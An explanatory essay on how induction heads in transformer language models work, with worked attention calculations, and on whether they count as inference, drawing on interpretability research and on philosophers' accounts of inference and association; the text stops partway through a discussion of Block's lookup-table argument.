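# Whether induction heads count as reasoning, and how to define reasoning in a neural network

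## How an induction head works and how the dispute began

An induction head is a small component of a language model that continues patterns that appeared earlier in a text. If the name "Lena Okafor" has appeared once and "Lena" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain the name by analogy with inductive reasoning, in which a reader who has seen B follow A earlier in a text might infer that B is more likely to follow A again.

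In very small models, researchers can trace this mechanism through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. What the component does there is largely clear, but people disagree about what to call it. Some see it as a first, very simple form of inference, meaning a step from premises to a conclusion, while others see it as a device for copying text. The disagreement bears on whether neural networks reason at all and what evidence from inside a network could show that they do.

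### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process the sequence in a series of layers. At each position, a transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers that initially encodes the token there. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. It can hold several pieces of information at once, because different directions in the vector can encode the token, its place in the text, and whatever earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

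Information passes from one position to another only through attention heads. (The other main components of a transformer, the multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each position separately.) To choose positions, an attention head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a matrix of weights, which gives a query. It multiplies the residual stream at every position so far by a different matrix, which gives each position a key. The score of position j is the dot product of query and key, the sum of the products of their matching entries:

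score(j) = query · key(j)

Transformers also divide the score by a constant, which makes no difference to the principle. The softmax function then turns the scores of all n positions into shares that add up to 1:

attention(j) = exp(score(j)) / [exp(score(1)) + … + exp(score(n))]

The exponential turns a moderate lead in score into a very large lead in attention. The head also computes a third vector at each position, the value, which determines what the head moves. It averages the values, weighted by their attention shares, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

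### The two-head circuit

A single attention head working only on the tokens cannot complete A B … A with B. At the second A, the head has to attend to the position that holds B, but B's embedding contains nothing that links it to A. A head in an earlier layer has to add that link. Olsson and colleagues therefore describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers, and they note that models with only one layer do not form induction heads.

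In a text that begins "Before the move on Monday morning Lena Okafor signed", "Lena" is at position 7 and "Okafor" is at position 8, assuming for simplicity that every word is one token. "Lena" occurs again at position 100, after the word "when".

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies the identity of the token there into the residual stream at the current position. The vector at position 8 therefore now encodes two tokens in different directions, "Okafor" as the token at that position and "Lena" as the token before it.

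The head in the later layer is the induction head proper. At position 100 it forms a query from the current token, "Lena". Its keys come from the records that the previous-token head has written, so the query matches a key wherever the token on record is "Lena". In an idealised version every token has a coordinate of its own. The query has an 8 in the coordinate for the current token and zeros elsewhere, and each key has a 1 in the coordinate for the token on record. The dot product is then 8 where the two tokens agree and 0 where they differ. Four of the hundred positions look like this:

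| Position | Token | Previous token on record | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Lena | morning | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | Okafor | Lena | 8 | 0.968 |
| 9 | signed | Okafor | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | Lena | when | 0 | 0.0003 |

The softmax produces these shares. The exponential of 8 is about 2,981 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so with one match and 99 other positions, the match receives 2,981 / (2,981 + 99), or about 0.97 of the attention. The query comes from the word "Lena", but the second head attends to "Okafor" rather than the earlier "Lena" because the first head lets it select a position by the word before it.

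The matching position's share of the attention depends heavily on the strength of the match. A score of 4 instead of 8 would give it only about 0.36 of the attention. In a text of 1,000 positions, a score of 8 would give it about 0.75. If "Lena" has occurred several times, the head divides its attention among the tokens that followed it. Suppose "Okafor" followed it three times and "Marsh" once within the hundred positions. Each of the four matches then gets about a quarter of the attention, and "Okafor" gets about 0.74 in total. An idealised induction head thus weights its candidates roughly by how often each has followed the current token.

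In the last step, the head adds a vector to the residual stream at position 100. The value at position 8 encodes the token "Okafor", so this vector raises the logit of "Okafor". Adding 5 to a logit, for instance, multiplies the odds of that token by about 148. If the rest of the model gave "Okafor" a probability of 0.001, this would raise the probability to about 0.13. Other components also add to the residual stream, so the induction head influences the prediction but doesn't determine it alone.

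Once "Okafor" is the current token, the procedure repeats. Position 9 stores "Okafor" as its previous token, so the head raises the probability of "signed". Repeating this step over many tokens reproduces whole passages. Olsson and colleagues give the example of a text that already contains "The cat sat on the mat". When "The cat" appears again, induction heads raise the probability of the rest of the sentence.

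The procedure doesn't depend on the words being names, or on "Lena Okafor" having appeared in the training data. A model could also predict common word pairs from a stored table, in which "San" makes "Francisco" likely. Olsson and colleagues contrast the induction head with such a table because the head's rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". They add in a note that some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of tokens, and that the separation of A from B is large but not complete. With that reservation, the head carries out a content-independent rule, which applies to any items in the right relation.

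### One name, two definitions

Anthropic's researchers have defined induction heads in two ways. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in an earlier paper on transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Their mechanistic definition includes both a behaviour, completing A B … A with B, and the circuit that produces it. The models were small enough that they could multiply out the weight matrices and trace the path from the previous-token head to the keys of the later head.

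Olsson and colleagues also wanted to study large models, where the MLPs and the number of layers make such an analysis much harder, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour. The experimenter feeds the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row and measures each head during the repetition. The prefix-matching score is the share of attention that the head gives to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated. The copying score is how much the head's output raises that token's logit compared with those of other tokens. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, with a clear subset of heads far above chance.

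The random tokens rule out another explanation for where the head attends. In ordinary text, a head might attend to an earlier word because it is a plausible continuation, whether or not it followed the current word before. In a random sequence, no token is more plausible than another, so only the earlier copy helps predict the next token.

A head that satisfies the mechanistic definition will also pass this test, but a head can pass the test without satisfying the definition. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why. (The post describes prefix matching as attention to the earlier A; in Olsson and colleagues' account, the head attends to B.) One reason is that several circuits can produce the same scores. A head might match two tokens instead of one. If a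 text has contained both "Lena Okafor" and "Aunt Lena Marsh", such a head can pick out "Marsh" after "Aunt Lena", where the two-head circuit would divide its attention between "Okafor" and "Marsh". In Redwood's experiments, induction heads did use longer matches to some extent. In a model that encodes positions, a circuit could also find the position of the earlier A and then attend to the next position, without any record of previous tokens.

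The two-head circuit does not fully explain induction heads, even in the small models where Elhage and colleagues found it. Redwood tested it by causal scrubbing, a method that replaces whatever a proposed explanation treats as irrelevant and measures how much of the model's performance remains. The induction circuit is probably the best choice if one has to name a single path through the model for each input to the head, but the heads use many more paths, and what these contribute is unclear. The post's author does not know whether the standard account is "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on".

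Random tokens are also unlike the text a head usually processes. A head may carry out complicated operations on ordinary prose and fall back on induction when the text offers nothing else to work with. *Some common confusion about induction heads* takes an example from research on how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Four of the heads in the circuit for this task rank in the top tenth of the model's heads on both scores, so all four count as behavioural induction heads. The scores don't show that these heads have different jobs. Two of them pass information, through intermediate heads, to the other two, which then move the name to the output.

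Low induction scores can also be misleading. In a discussion below the post, its author reports that researchers replaced the distant part of the text that a given head received and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on distant text although they scored low as induction heads, and what they do is unknown.

The difference between the definitions matters in a dispute about reasoning. A high score on random tokens is good evidence that a head can apply the rule to arbitrary items, but weak evidence about how it does so, and weaker still about what the same head does on ordinary prose. The best-known claim for the importance of induction heads, made by Olsson and colleagues, relies on the behavioural definition. They proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, in which material in the prompt improves a model's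 predictions without changing its weights. They called the evidence for large models mainly correlational. Anyone who combines the circuit found in two-layer models with the importance proposed for induction heads in large ones is using findings based on two definitions, and needs a further argument that the same mechanism is at work in both.

### The exchange of 2023

An early, short exchange over whether induction heads reason began with an aside in Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published on 17 August 2023. Segerie attacked most of the reasons people give for expecting interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, to make AI safer. Near the beginning, Segerie recalled giving a talk on interpretability and being asked afterwards what the point of it was, then questioned the value of a few well-known results. Segerie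 called pictures of what an image model's components respond to pretty but asked whether they were useful, and had never seen anyone in industry use a popular method for marking the pixels that matter to a classification. On induction heads, Segerie remarked that researchers were perhaps "on track to retro engineer the mechanism of regex in LLMs".

A regex, or regular expression, is a formula that describes a pattern of characters so that a program can find all the text that matches it. Programmers use regexes for routine work such as finding the dates in a document, and nobody supposes that this involves thinking. The comparison therefore implies that the circuit is real but belongs with the simpler tools of computing. Segerie did not defend the comparison at length, and immediately added that these remarks come from feeling and "are not real arguments".

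The essay later treats induction heads more carefully. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and one of Olsson's co-authors, had suggested that understanding a model's insides could help predict future systems, citing the sudden appearance of induction heads during training as an example. Segerie answered that researchers had found the sudden gain through ordinary measurements, by tracking the model's errors and having it copy random sequences, and that interpretability only showed that the heads appeared at the same time. Segerie also thought that people had studied induction heads because they were easy to study. The essay also cites Redwood's work on a two-layer model, where four rounds of refinement produced an explanation of the heads that recovered 86 percent of the model's performance on its training measure. Segerie took this as a sign of how hard reverse engineering is even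 in a toy case. These objections concern the value of the research and leave open what kind of process an induction head carries out.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician with students at the University of Melbourne, replied to that question in a comment under the essay. He works on singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. The theory gives an account of phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in what a model has learned. Murfet discussed it at length the following year in *31* (2024), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. In other comments, he said he found the evidence convincing that induction heads appear in a phase transition, and that he and his colleagues were studying induction heads with the theory's tools.

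Murfet objected to Segerie's dismissal: "You can't dismiss modus ponens as 'just regex'. That's the heart of logic!" Modus ponens is the rule that leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". *Beware Natural Language Logic*, a short post about the misuse of the rule in argument, gives an example: if people should leave a burning building, and this building is burning, then they should leave it. Murfet did not explain how the parts of the rule correspond to the parts of the circuit. The choice of rule is also a little surprising, because modus ponens belongs to deductive logic, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, while Olsson and colleagues named the heads after inductive reasoning, where true premises only make the conclusion likely.

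In the rest of the comment, Murfet explains why the matter seemed important to him. Many people, he says, worry about AI because they believe that current systems reason in some rough sense, and that this ability will grow with scale until it exceeds the human one. Many intelligent outsiders are unmoved because they doubt that the systems do anything like reasoning. Murfet regarded Olsson and colleagues' paper as "nontrivial evidence for the emergence of internal computations resembling reasoning", and expected further interpretability research to strengthen the case. This wording is more careful than the line about the heart of logic, since he claims only a resemblance to reasoning, and "nontrivial evidence" can fall well short of proof.

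Nobody seems to have answered Murfet. The debate under the essay was mostly about whether interpretability deserves the effort researchers put into it. Richard Ngo, for example, called it the "clear best bet" for a principled understanding of deep learning, and Segerie and others disputed this. Segerie later reviewed the essay heading by heading, conceded that some of its claims had become incorrect, and wrote that newer methods had made interpretability look more feasible. Segerie didn't address the comparison with regex or Murfet's objection to it in the review.

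The exchange produced two opposing views, neither of them worked out. Murfet sees an induction head as performing a simple inference, because it applies a general rule to a particular case whatever the tokens are. In Segerie's view, the head finds a match and copies what comes next, and calling this reasoning misdescribes a text-processing routine. A third option is to treat "does it reason?" as a poor question and instead measure how general a circuit's rule is, how far its steps combine and how much of the model's behaviour depends on it. Experiments could address part of the disagreement by testing whether such heads work only on particular tokens or also on abstract roles, and whether one induction step can supply the starting point for another. But experiments can't settle what "reasoning" means, and without some agreement on that, no result about a circuit can count for either side.

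## The case that an induction head makes a simple inference

### The comparison with modus ponens

The correspondence that Murfet left unexplained, between the parts of modus ponens and the parts of the circuit, is easy to fill in. For the text that contains "Lena Okafor" once and later returns to "Lena", it looks like this:

| Modus ponens | In the text | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| If A, then B | "Lena Okafor" at positions 7 and 8 | The vector at position 8 encodes "Okafor" as the token there and "Lena" as the token before it |
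| A | "Lena" at position 100 | The query from "Lena" matches the key at position 8 |
| Therefore B | "Okafor" becomes more likely as the next token | The head copies "Okafor" from position 8 and raises its logit |

Logicians call the last step detachment because the reasoner takes B out of the conditional and asserts it alone. The idealised head does something similar when it moves "Okafor", but not the record of "Lena", to position 100.

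Modus ponens also works in only one direction. "If A then B" and B don't together imply A, and concluding A from them is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. An induction head is one-directional in the same way. When the current token is "Okafor", the head promotes "signed" but not "Lena". *Inferential Transitions*, by the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), describes an experiment in which people show a comparable pattern. Subjects read "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then p appeared for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice it. This made q come to mind more readily, but flashing q did not do the same for p. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that people draw some inferences automatically and without awareness, so the speed and simplicity of a step don't disqualify it as an inference.

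Finally, modus ponens holds whatever A and B mean, and the induction circuit also works largely regardless of what the tokens mean. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguished heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words, and found that models need the token-level heads to copy nonsense. When they ablated those heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, classify the induction circuit as a "non-content-specific" computation, the philosopher Nicholas Shea's term for one that follows a content-independent rule. They compare the part of the residual stream that holds the previous token to a variable in a computer program. One head stores a value there, whatever it is, and another head reads it later. A stored table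 of word pairs would instead have a separate entry for each pair.

### Deduction or induction

The comparison with deduction is weakest at the conditional. A text that contains "Lena Okafor" shows that "Okafor" followed "Lena" once, but the deduction needs the premise that it always does. If the text later continues with "Lena Marsh", the circuit's conclusion is false even though the earlier pair did occur and the current word is "Lena", whereas a valid deduction from true premises can't have a false conclusion.

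The deductive reading faces two objections even if we move the conditional from the text into the head. The head's own rule would then be the conditional: if Y followed X earlier and X is the current token, raise the probability of Y. Given this rule and the text, the rise in probability follows with certainty. The first objection is that, by this standard, a thermostat performs modus ponens whenever the room gets cold, and so does everything else that behaves regularly. The second is that the move treats a rule of inference as a premise. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that a reasoner who had to add every rule of inference to the premises would need a further rule to apply each one, without end. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use this regress to argue that a mind can't explicitly represent all the rules it follows. The head's rule is likewise how it gets from premises to conclusion, so its only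 premises are the earlier pair and the current token.

With those premises, the step is inductive. *A critical look at "critical thinking"* (2013), a blog post, gives the textbook form, enumerative induction: if all or most Js so far were Ks, the next J will be a K, at least with some probability. Here the Js are occurrences of "Lena" and the Ks are words followed by "Okafor". If "Lena Okafor" has appeared only once, the sample has one member. Olsson and colleagues likewise describe the heads as attending to the tokens that "basic induction" over the context would predict.

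An induction head is more accurately described as going directly from earlier cases to the present one than as inferring in two steps. In the two-step version, the head would first generalise from the earlier case ("Okafor" tends to follow "Lena") and then apply the generalisation to the new "Lena", and the application would look like modus ponens again, with a probability attached. The circuit doesn't support this division very well, because the previous-token head stores a particular fact about position 8 and no component stores anything about "Lena" in general. Where "Lena" has occurred several times, the induction head averages over the matching positions. This average is the closest the circuit comes to a generalisation, and it exists only while the head is making its prediction.

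If the step is inductive, the head is no longer connected with deduction, and Murfet's line about the heart of logic does not apply to it. We can still say that the head infers, because inductive steps are inferences too, and most everyday reasoning consists of them.

The case for inference relied on the head applying the same rule whatever the tokens are. That is a strength in deduction, where validity depends on form alone. But *A critical look at "critical thinking"* points out that form is not enough for induction. To judge whether the next J will be a K, one has to know what sort of things Js and Ks are and how much they vary. The surname that followed a first name earlier in a text is likely to follow it again, but the noun that followed "the" is not, because "the" comes before hundreds of different nouns in any long text. A head that treated "Lena Okafor" and "the cat" in exactly the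 same way would be applying a general rule but reasoning badly. The more a head's rule depends only on form, as logic does, the cruder it is as induction, unless something makes the head sensitive to context.

### When a token has had several successors

Some heads do have this sensitivity. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and recorded where the heads attended. One head favoured the most recent repetition, another favoured the first, and a third spread its attention about equally over all of them. A fourth covered all the repetitions but also attended to the words around the successor. Every repetition had the same next word, so these differences did not affect which token a head would promote.

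They would matter where the successors disagree. Saanum and Schulz therefore scrambled the words of the third repetition so that it no longer helped predict the others, and two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. Then they made three scrambled versions of the phrase, so that the same word had different successors in different versions, and repeated each version three times in mixed order. Most of the heads came to prefer successors from the matching version. One of these heads attended to all versions equally for the first three repetitions before narrowing its attention to the matching one.

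These results come from attention patterns for a single phrase, and attention alone doesn't show that a head affects the prediction. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested that effect by ablating heads. It used random tokens in chunks such as *a b c*, *b c a* and *c b a*, shuffled into long sequences. Because *c* is followed by *a* in one chunk and *b* in another, a head has to identify the chunk to attend to the right successor. In three Qwen2.5 models, some induction heads in later layers learned to do this, while others in earlier layers did not. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and made the largest model much worse. Ablating equally many other heads had little effect.

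The same division appeared in ordinary sentences. One prompt links San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, and ends with the writer realising, after seeing the Alamo, how much they liked "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio", while a static one attended about equally to both names. The pattern held on average over 16 such sentences, each in two orders.

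It is fair to see a simple form of weighing evidence here, though more in the rest of the model than in the head itself. A head that always favours the latest or the first occurrence is not weighing evidence. One that spreads its attention over all matches comes closer, because it favours the token that followed them more often. Heads can also favour better matches. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that heads in the language model Mistral-7B favour an earlier passage more when it matches a longer run of the recent text. Counting the tokens that followed earlier occurrences reproduces part of what these heads contribute, but the heads also select between occurrences by content when none has a longer match than the others.

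Which token an induction head attends to depends on information that the head doesn't produce. Saanum and colleagues found earlier heads whose output shows whether the current chunk is of the same type as the one before. When they ablated one of these in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost lost the ability to pick those from the right chunk. One of their test sentences names two cousins, David Chen and David Lee, and says that the writer called the one whose last name is only three letters long. Some part of the model has to count letters to arrive at "Lee". If an induction head then attends to "Lee", it is using a result that other parts of the model computed.

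This evidence partly reconciles general rules with good induction. With random tokens, the adaptive heads rely only on the order in which tokens occurred, so their rule is still independent of content and only has a longer "if" part: if *c* comes up in a chunk of this type, expect *a*. The Alamo sentence is different because the useful clue, a link between two names, depends on content.

### Bare inferential transitions

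Whether this simple step counts as inference depends on what inference requires. The philosopher Paul Boghossian sets a demanding condition, that the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum developed their account in opposition to this view, and they ask what kind of process inference is, setting aside whether it gives the thinker good grounds for a belief. In one of their examples, a nosy landlord usually opens a woman's front door, but she knows he is abroad. While absorbed in Descartes, she doesn't consciously notice the door opening, and a moment later she believes that her roommate is home. Mere association would have brought the landlord to mind, so they argue that she inferred her belief without being aware of doing so. An induction head that simply weighted past cases by their frequency would, like association, have produced the landlord.

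They call the basic process a bare inferential transition. A step from one mental state to another is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are discursive, which means that they have parts in the way a sentence does.
2. The system has a rule built into its architecture, and the states satisfy the "if" and the "then" of that rule because of how their parts fit together.
3. No other factor is responsible for the step.

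The induction head largely meets the requirement that the rule be built into the system's architecture. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a rule is built in if a state that satisfies the "if" part always leads to one that satisfies the "then" part, unless a malfunction or another system interferes. The system need not represent the rule anywhere. This sense of "architecture" is broader than the one in machine learning, where the word usually means the design that engineers fix before training and so excludes the induction rule, which is learned in the weights. An induction head in a trained model fits the broader sense, but other components often outweigh it, so the condition fits the circuit better than the model as a whole.

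The rule also has to be formal. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a system that goes from IT IS RAINING to THE STREETS ARE WET as a fixed routine. Its rule is about rain and streets, so the rule isn't logical and the step isn't an inference. A stored link from "San" to "Francisco" is the same type of routine. The induction head's rule depends only on the order of tokens and whether two tokens are the same, not on particular words. An inductive rule could still qualify in principle, since Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect their account to extend to induction if something in the mind attaches probabilities to structured thoughts. Attention shares and logits are graded, but showing that they play that role takes further argument.

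The idealised circuit leaves no room for other factors, but real heads do. Redwood's experiments found that these heads use many more paths than the standard account includes.

The discursive condition is the hard one to meet. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain it by contrasting the sentence "Bananas are often yellow" with a picture of a yellow banana. The sentence divides properly into words and phrases, and cutting it elsewhere leaves meaningless fragments such as "nas a", whereas any piece of the picture shows part of the scene. By this test, the vector at position 8 is more like the sentence. It divides into "the token here is Okafor" and "the token before is Lena", and the two heads write and read these parts separately. Cutting the list of numbers in half would normally yield nothing meaningful. The parts also have roles, since swapping "Lena" and "Okafor" would produce a different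 record, with different effects on the head.

The record can also be false. Millière and Buckner give three criteria that mainstream theories set for representation: a state must carry information about something, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting that thing. If an experimenter overwrote the record at position 8 so that it encoded "Omar" as the previous token, the head would promote "Okafor" after "Omar" because of a false record.

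This does not make the vector a thought structured like a full sentence. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, cite evidence that transformers do not bind variables to values, which a discursive system would do, and that language models combine parts into wholes only to a limited extent. They also cite an argument that a model can represent structure without having structured representations.

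The doubt about variables no longer holds for transformers in general. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on programs that assign numbers to letters, and the model gave the right value for a letter in more than 99.9 percent of unseen programs. They swapped internal vectors between runs with different numbers and showed that the model had learned to use the residual stream as an addressable memory. However, their model was trained only on such programs, and a model trained on ordinary text might bind variables less strictly. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2025) proposes an intermediate reading, in which attention binds items to roles only approximately, which would help explain why language models sometimes confuse variables. This is an interpretation of transformers, not an experimental finding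 about induction heads.

A partly discursive format may be enough for inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether going from BROWN COW to COW is an inference, although neither is a complete proposition. The step from a stored pair to "Okafor" seems about as rich as that. But their account covers only steps between thoughts. Without that restriction, a regex engine that searched a file for "Lena" and returned the next word would pass much the same test, since it too applies a formal rule to structured data. On this account, the head can be like a regex engine and still infer, so the dispute is about whether its states are thoughts.

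### Association and Buckner's lowest bounds

Even if the states an induction head connects are thoughts, the step between them might be mere association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish inference from association by how each can change. Someone who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. Reasons like this don't change an association, which weakens only through conditioning, such as extinction, where one of the associated things keeps appearing without the other. Gottlieb and colleagues apply this test to language models and conclude that, if the models think, they only associate. They compare further training on new text to extinction, and training by human ratings to conditioning with rewards and penalties. In their view, arguing with a model in a chat doesn't change its beliefs, because those would have to be in its weights, which stay fixed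 during the conversation.

The induction head is hard to fit into this scheme because the link between "Lena" and "Okafor" is in the prompt, not in the weights. Extinction does seem to weaken that link. If "Lena Marsh" occurs nine times after one "Lena Okafor", the idealised head gives "Okafor" only about a tenth of its attention. But those nine cases are also good evidence that "Marsh" will come next, so a rational predictor would shift the same way. This makes extinction hard to distinguish from learning from evidence when the rule is about what follows what.

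A stated correction can distinguish association from inference. Suppose a text has contained "Lena Okafor" and "Lena Marsh" once each, so the idealised head divides its attention equally between the surnames. The author then adds, "I was wrong to write Lena Okafor." A reader would drop "Okafor". But for the head, the correction adds another instance of "Okafor" after "Lena", which raises that surname's share of attention to about two thirds. Other parts of the model may well use the correction to override the head, but the basic circuit strengthens its prediction when given a reason against it. This is the best evidence that the circuit on its own is closer to association than to inference in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense.

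Cameron Buckner's 2019 account of the "lowest bounds" of rational inference makes this less damaging. As Gottlieb and colleagues summarise it, Buckner wants a theory that covers animals and infants, who have no language, and denies that there is a sharp line between association and inference. On his account, the simplest inference is a flexible judgement that the present situation is similar to certain earlier ones. His example is a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, whose kicks can kill, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness there sees a giraffe as a danger in one setting and as prey in another. She recognises a type of situation from her own experience and acts on it without applying a formal rule.

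An induction head relies on similarity, because the dot product of query and key measures how well two vectors match. Millière and Buckner describe induction heads in these terms, writing that a head attends to whichever earlier token is most similar to the current one and then to the token after it. They add that the match need not be exact, so after "the cat sat on the mat", a head can treat "The dog" as the start of a similar sequence.

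Flexibility is harder to find in the basic circuit, which responds to "Lena" in the same way whatever the context. The adaptive heads of Saanum and colleagues are much more like the lioness, since "San" is an ambiguous cue and the mention of the Alamo resolves it. One difference is that lions learn from the results of their hunts. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the heads might likewise adapt through some signal of prediction error within the prompt, but the heads' attention patterns don't show one. Buckner is also mainly concerned with choosing actions based on beliefs and desires, whereas a head only adjusts a prediction. Gottlieb and colleagues think a similar account would work for forming beliefs.

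The plain circuit is the better candidate for a bare inferential transition because it applies a strict rule to any pair of tokens, while the adaptive heads are better candidates for Buckner's kind of inference because they respond to context. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, a post on a philosophy blog, proposes a continuum from merely causal steps to conscious reasoning in language. Both kinds of head belong near the causal end of this continuum, with the adaptive heads somewhat closer to conscious reasoning.

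## The case that an induction head only copies

A sceptic can accept all the findings about the induction circuit and still deny that it infers. On the sceptic's view, the two heads keep a record, match it and copy "Okafor" forward, and in the idealised version this description fully predicts the output. Adding that the head inferred "Okafor" doesn't improve the prediction, and it suggests that the circuit has a reason for expecting "Okafor" and some allowance for being wrong, both of which it seems to lack.

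The record at position 8 encodes that "Lena" came before "Okafor", but nothing in the circuit encodes that this makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. Copying works well because texts repeat themselves, which is presumably why training produced the head, but the head does not represent this fact about the training data.

The head's attention shares measure only how well one position matches compared with the rest, so they are not degrees of confidence. In the hundred-position example, one earlier "Lena Okafor" attracted 0.968 of the attention. Four of them, with no rival surname, would together attract (4 × 2,981) / (4 × 2,981 + 96), or 0.992. If the single case adds 5 to the logit of "Okafor", the four cases together add about 5.12, which makes the odds only about 13 percent higher. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for enumerative induction, responds much more to the extra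 evidence. After s successes in n trials, it gives another success a probability of (s + 1) / (n + 2). That is 2/3 after one success in one trial and 5/6 after four in four, so the odds rise from 2:1 to 5:1. The head divides its attention once the text contains a rival such as "Lena Marsh", but before then nothing in it corresponds to the possibility that another surname will follow.

The heads that copy single tokens also seem to copy verbatim. As Feucht and colleagues ablated more of these heads in the language model Llama-2-7b, its ability to copy nonsense declined much sooner than its ability to do tasks that depend on meaning, such as translating a word or giving its synonym. Ablating the heads that copy whole words had the opposite effect.

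"It only copies" is a better objection than "it only multiplies matrices". Millière and Buckner call the matrix argument a re-description fallacy, because it describes everything a language model does without identifying the causal mechanisms at work. The claim that an induction head copies does describe a mechanism, and it is true of the idealised two-head circuit, so the dispute is over whether "only" is justified.

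### The comparison with regex

Segerie's remark about regex is precise enough to check. In the strict computer science sense, regular expressions describe exactly the patterns that a finite-state machine can recognise. Such a machine has a fixed number of states and reads one symbol at a time. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state.

Suppose that an induction head always promotes the token that most recently followed the current one. This is a simplification, but one of the heads that Saanum and Schulz studied did favour the most recent repetition. To do the same job over a vocabulary of V tokens, a finite-state machine has to remember the current token, for which there are V possibilities. It also has to remember the last successor of every token, or that the token has had none yet, which makes V + 1 possibilities for each of the V tokens. The number of states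 is therefore at most

V × (V + 1)^V

For a vocabulary of four tokens, this is 4 × 5^4, or 2,500. (The calculation is the author's own.) If the four tokens are "Lena", "Okafor", "Marsh" and "signed", then after the text "Lena Okafor signed Lena" the machine is in this state:

| Token | Last successor |
|---|---|
| Lena (current token) | Okafor |
| Okafor | signed |
| signed | Lena |
| Marsh | none yet |

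The machine predicts "Okafor". If "Marsh" comes next instead, the machine moves to a state in which "Marsh" is the current token and also the last successor of "Lena". Some of the 2,500 states never occur, such as those in which "signed" is the last successor of "Okafor" but has no successor itself and is not the current token.

Segerie's comparison is therefore right about what the simplified head computes. A head that weights successors by their frequency is harder for a finite-state machine to imitate, because the machine would have to keep counts, which have no upper limit in an endless text. But a language model processes only a limited number of tokens at a time, so a larger finite-state machine could imitate this head too.

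However, the same argument applies to the whole model. A limited vocabulary and a limited length allow only finitely many texts, so we can describe any such model as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one. A computer that checks mathematical proofs also has finitely many states, because its memory is finite. If having finitely many states ruled out reasoning, no physical machine with limited memory could reason, and the comparison would not show anything specific about induction heads.

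The comparison is less accurate about how the circuit works. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for which the formula gives a state count about 236,000 digits long. No physical device could list that many states one by one. The circuit instead keeps one record for each position in the text and applies the same matching operation to all of them. A programmer wouldn't list the states either, since a table with one entry per token, which the program overwrites as it reads, would do the same job in about 100 kilobytes.

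The regexes that programmers use are often more powerful than the strict kind. Many allow backreferences, which let a pattern require an earlier word to occur again. A short pattern can then find an earlier occurrence of a text's last word and return the word that followed it, whatever the words are. This is the best version of Segerie's comparison, because such a pattern resembles the induction head in its method as well as its results.

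### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether a system is intelligent can depend on how it produces its behaviour. He used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, not being clever. He was arguing against the view, inspired by the Turing test, that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

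Block imagines a machine that can reply sensibly throughout an hour of typed conversation. The number of conversations that people can type in an hour is huge but finite, so a team of programmers could in principle record every one in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, yet Block thinks that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it shows belongs to the programmers.

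One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence.

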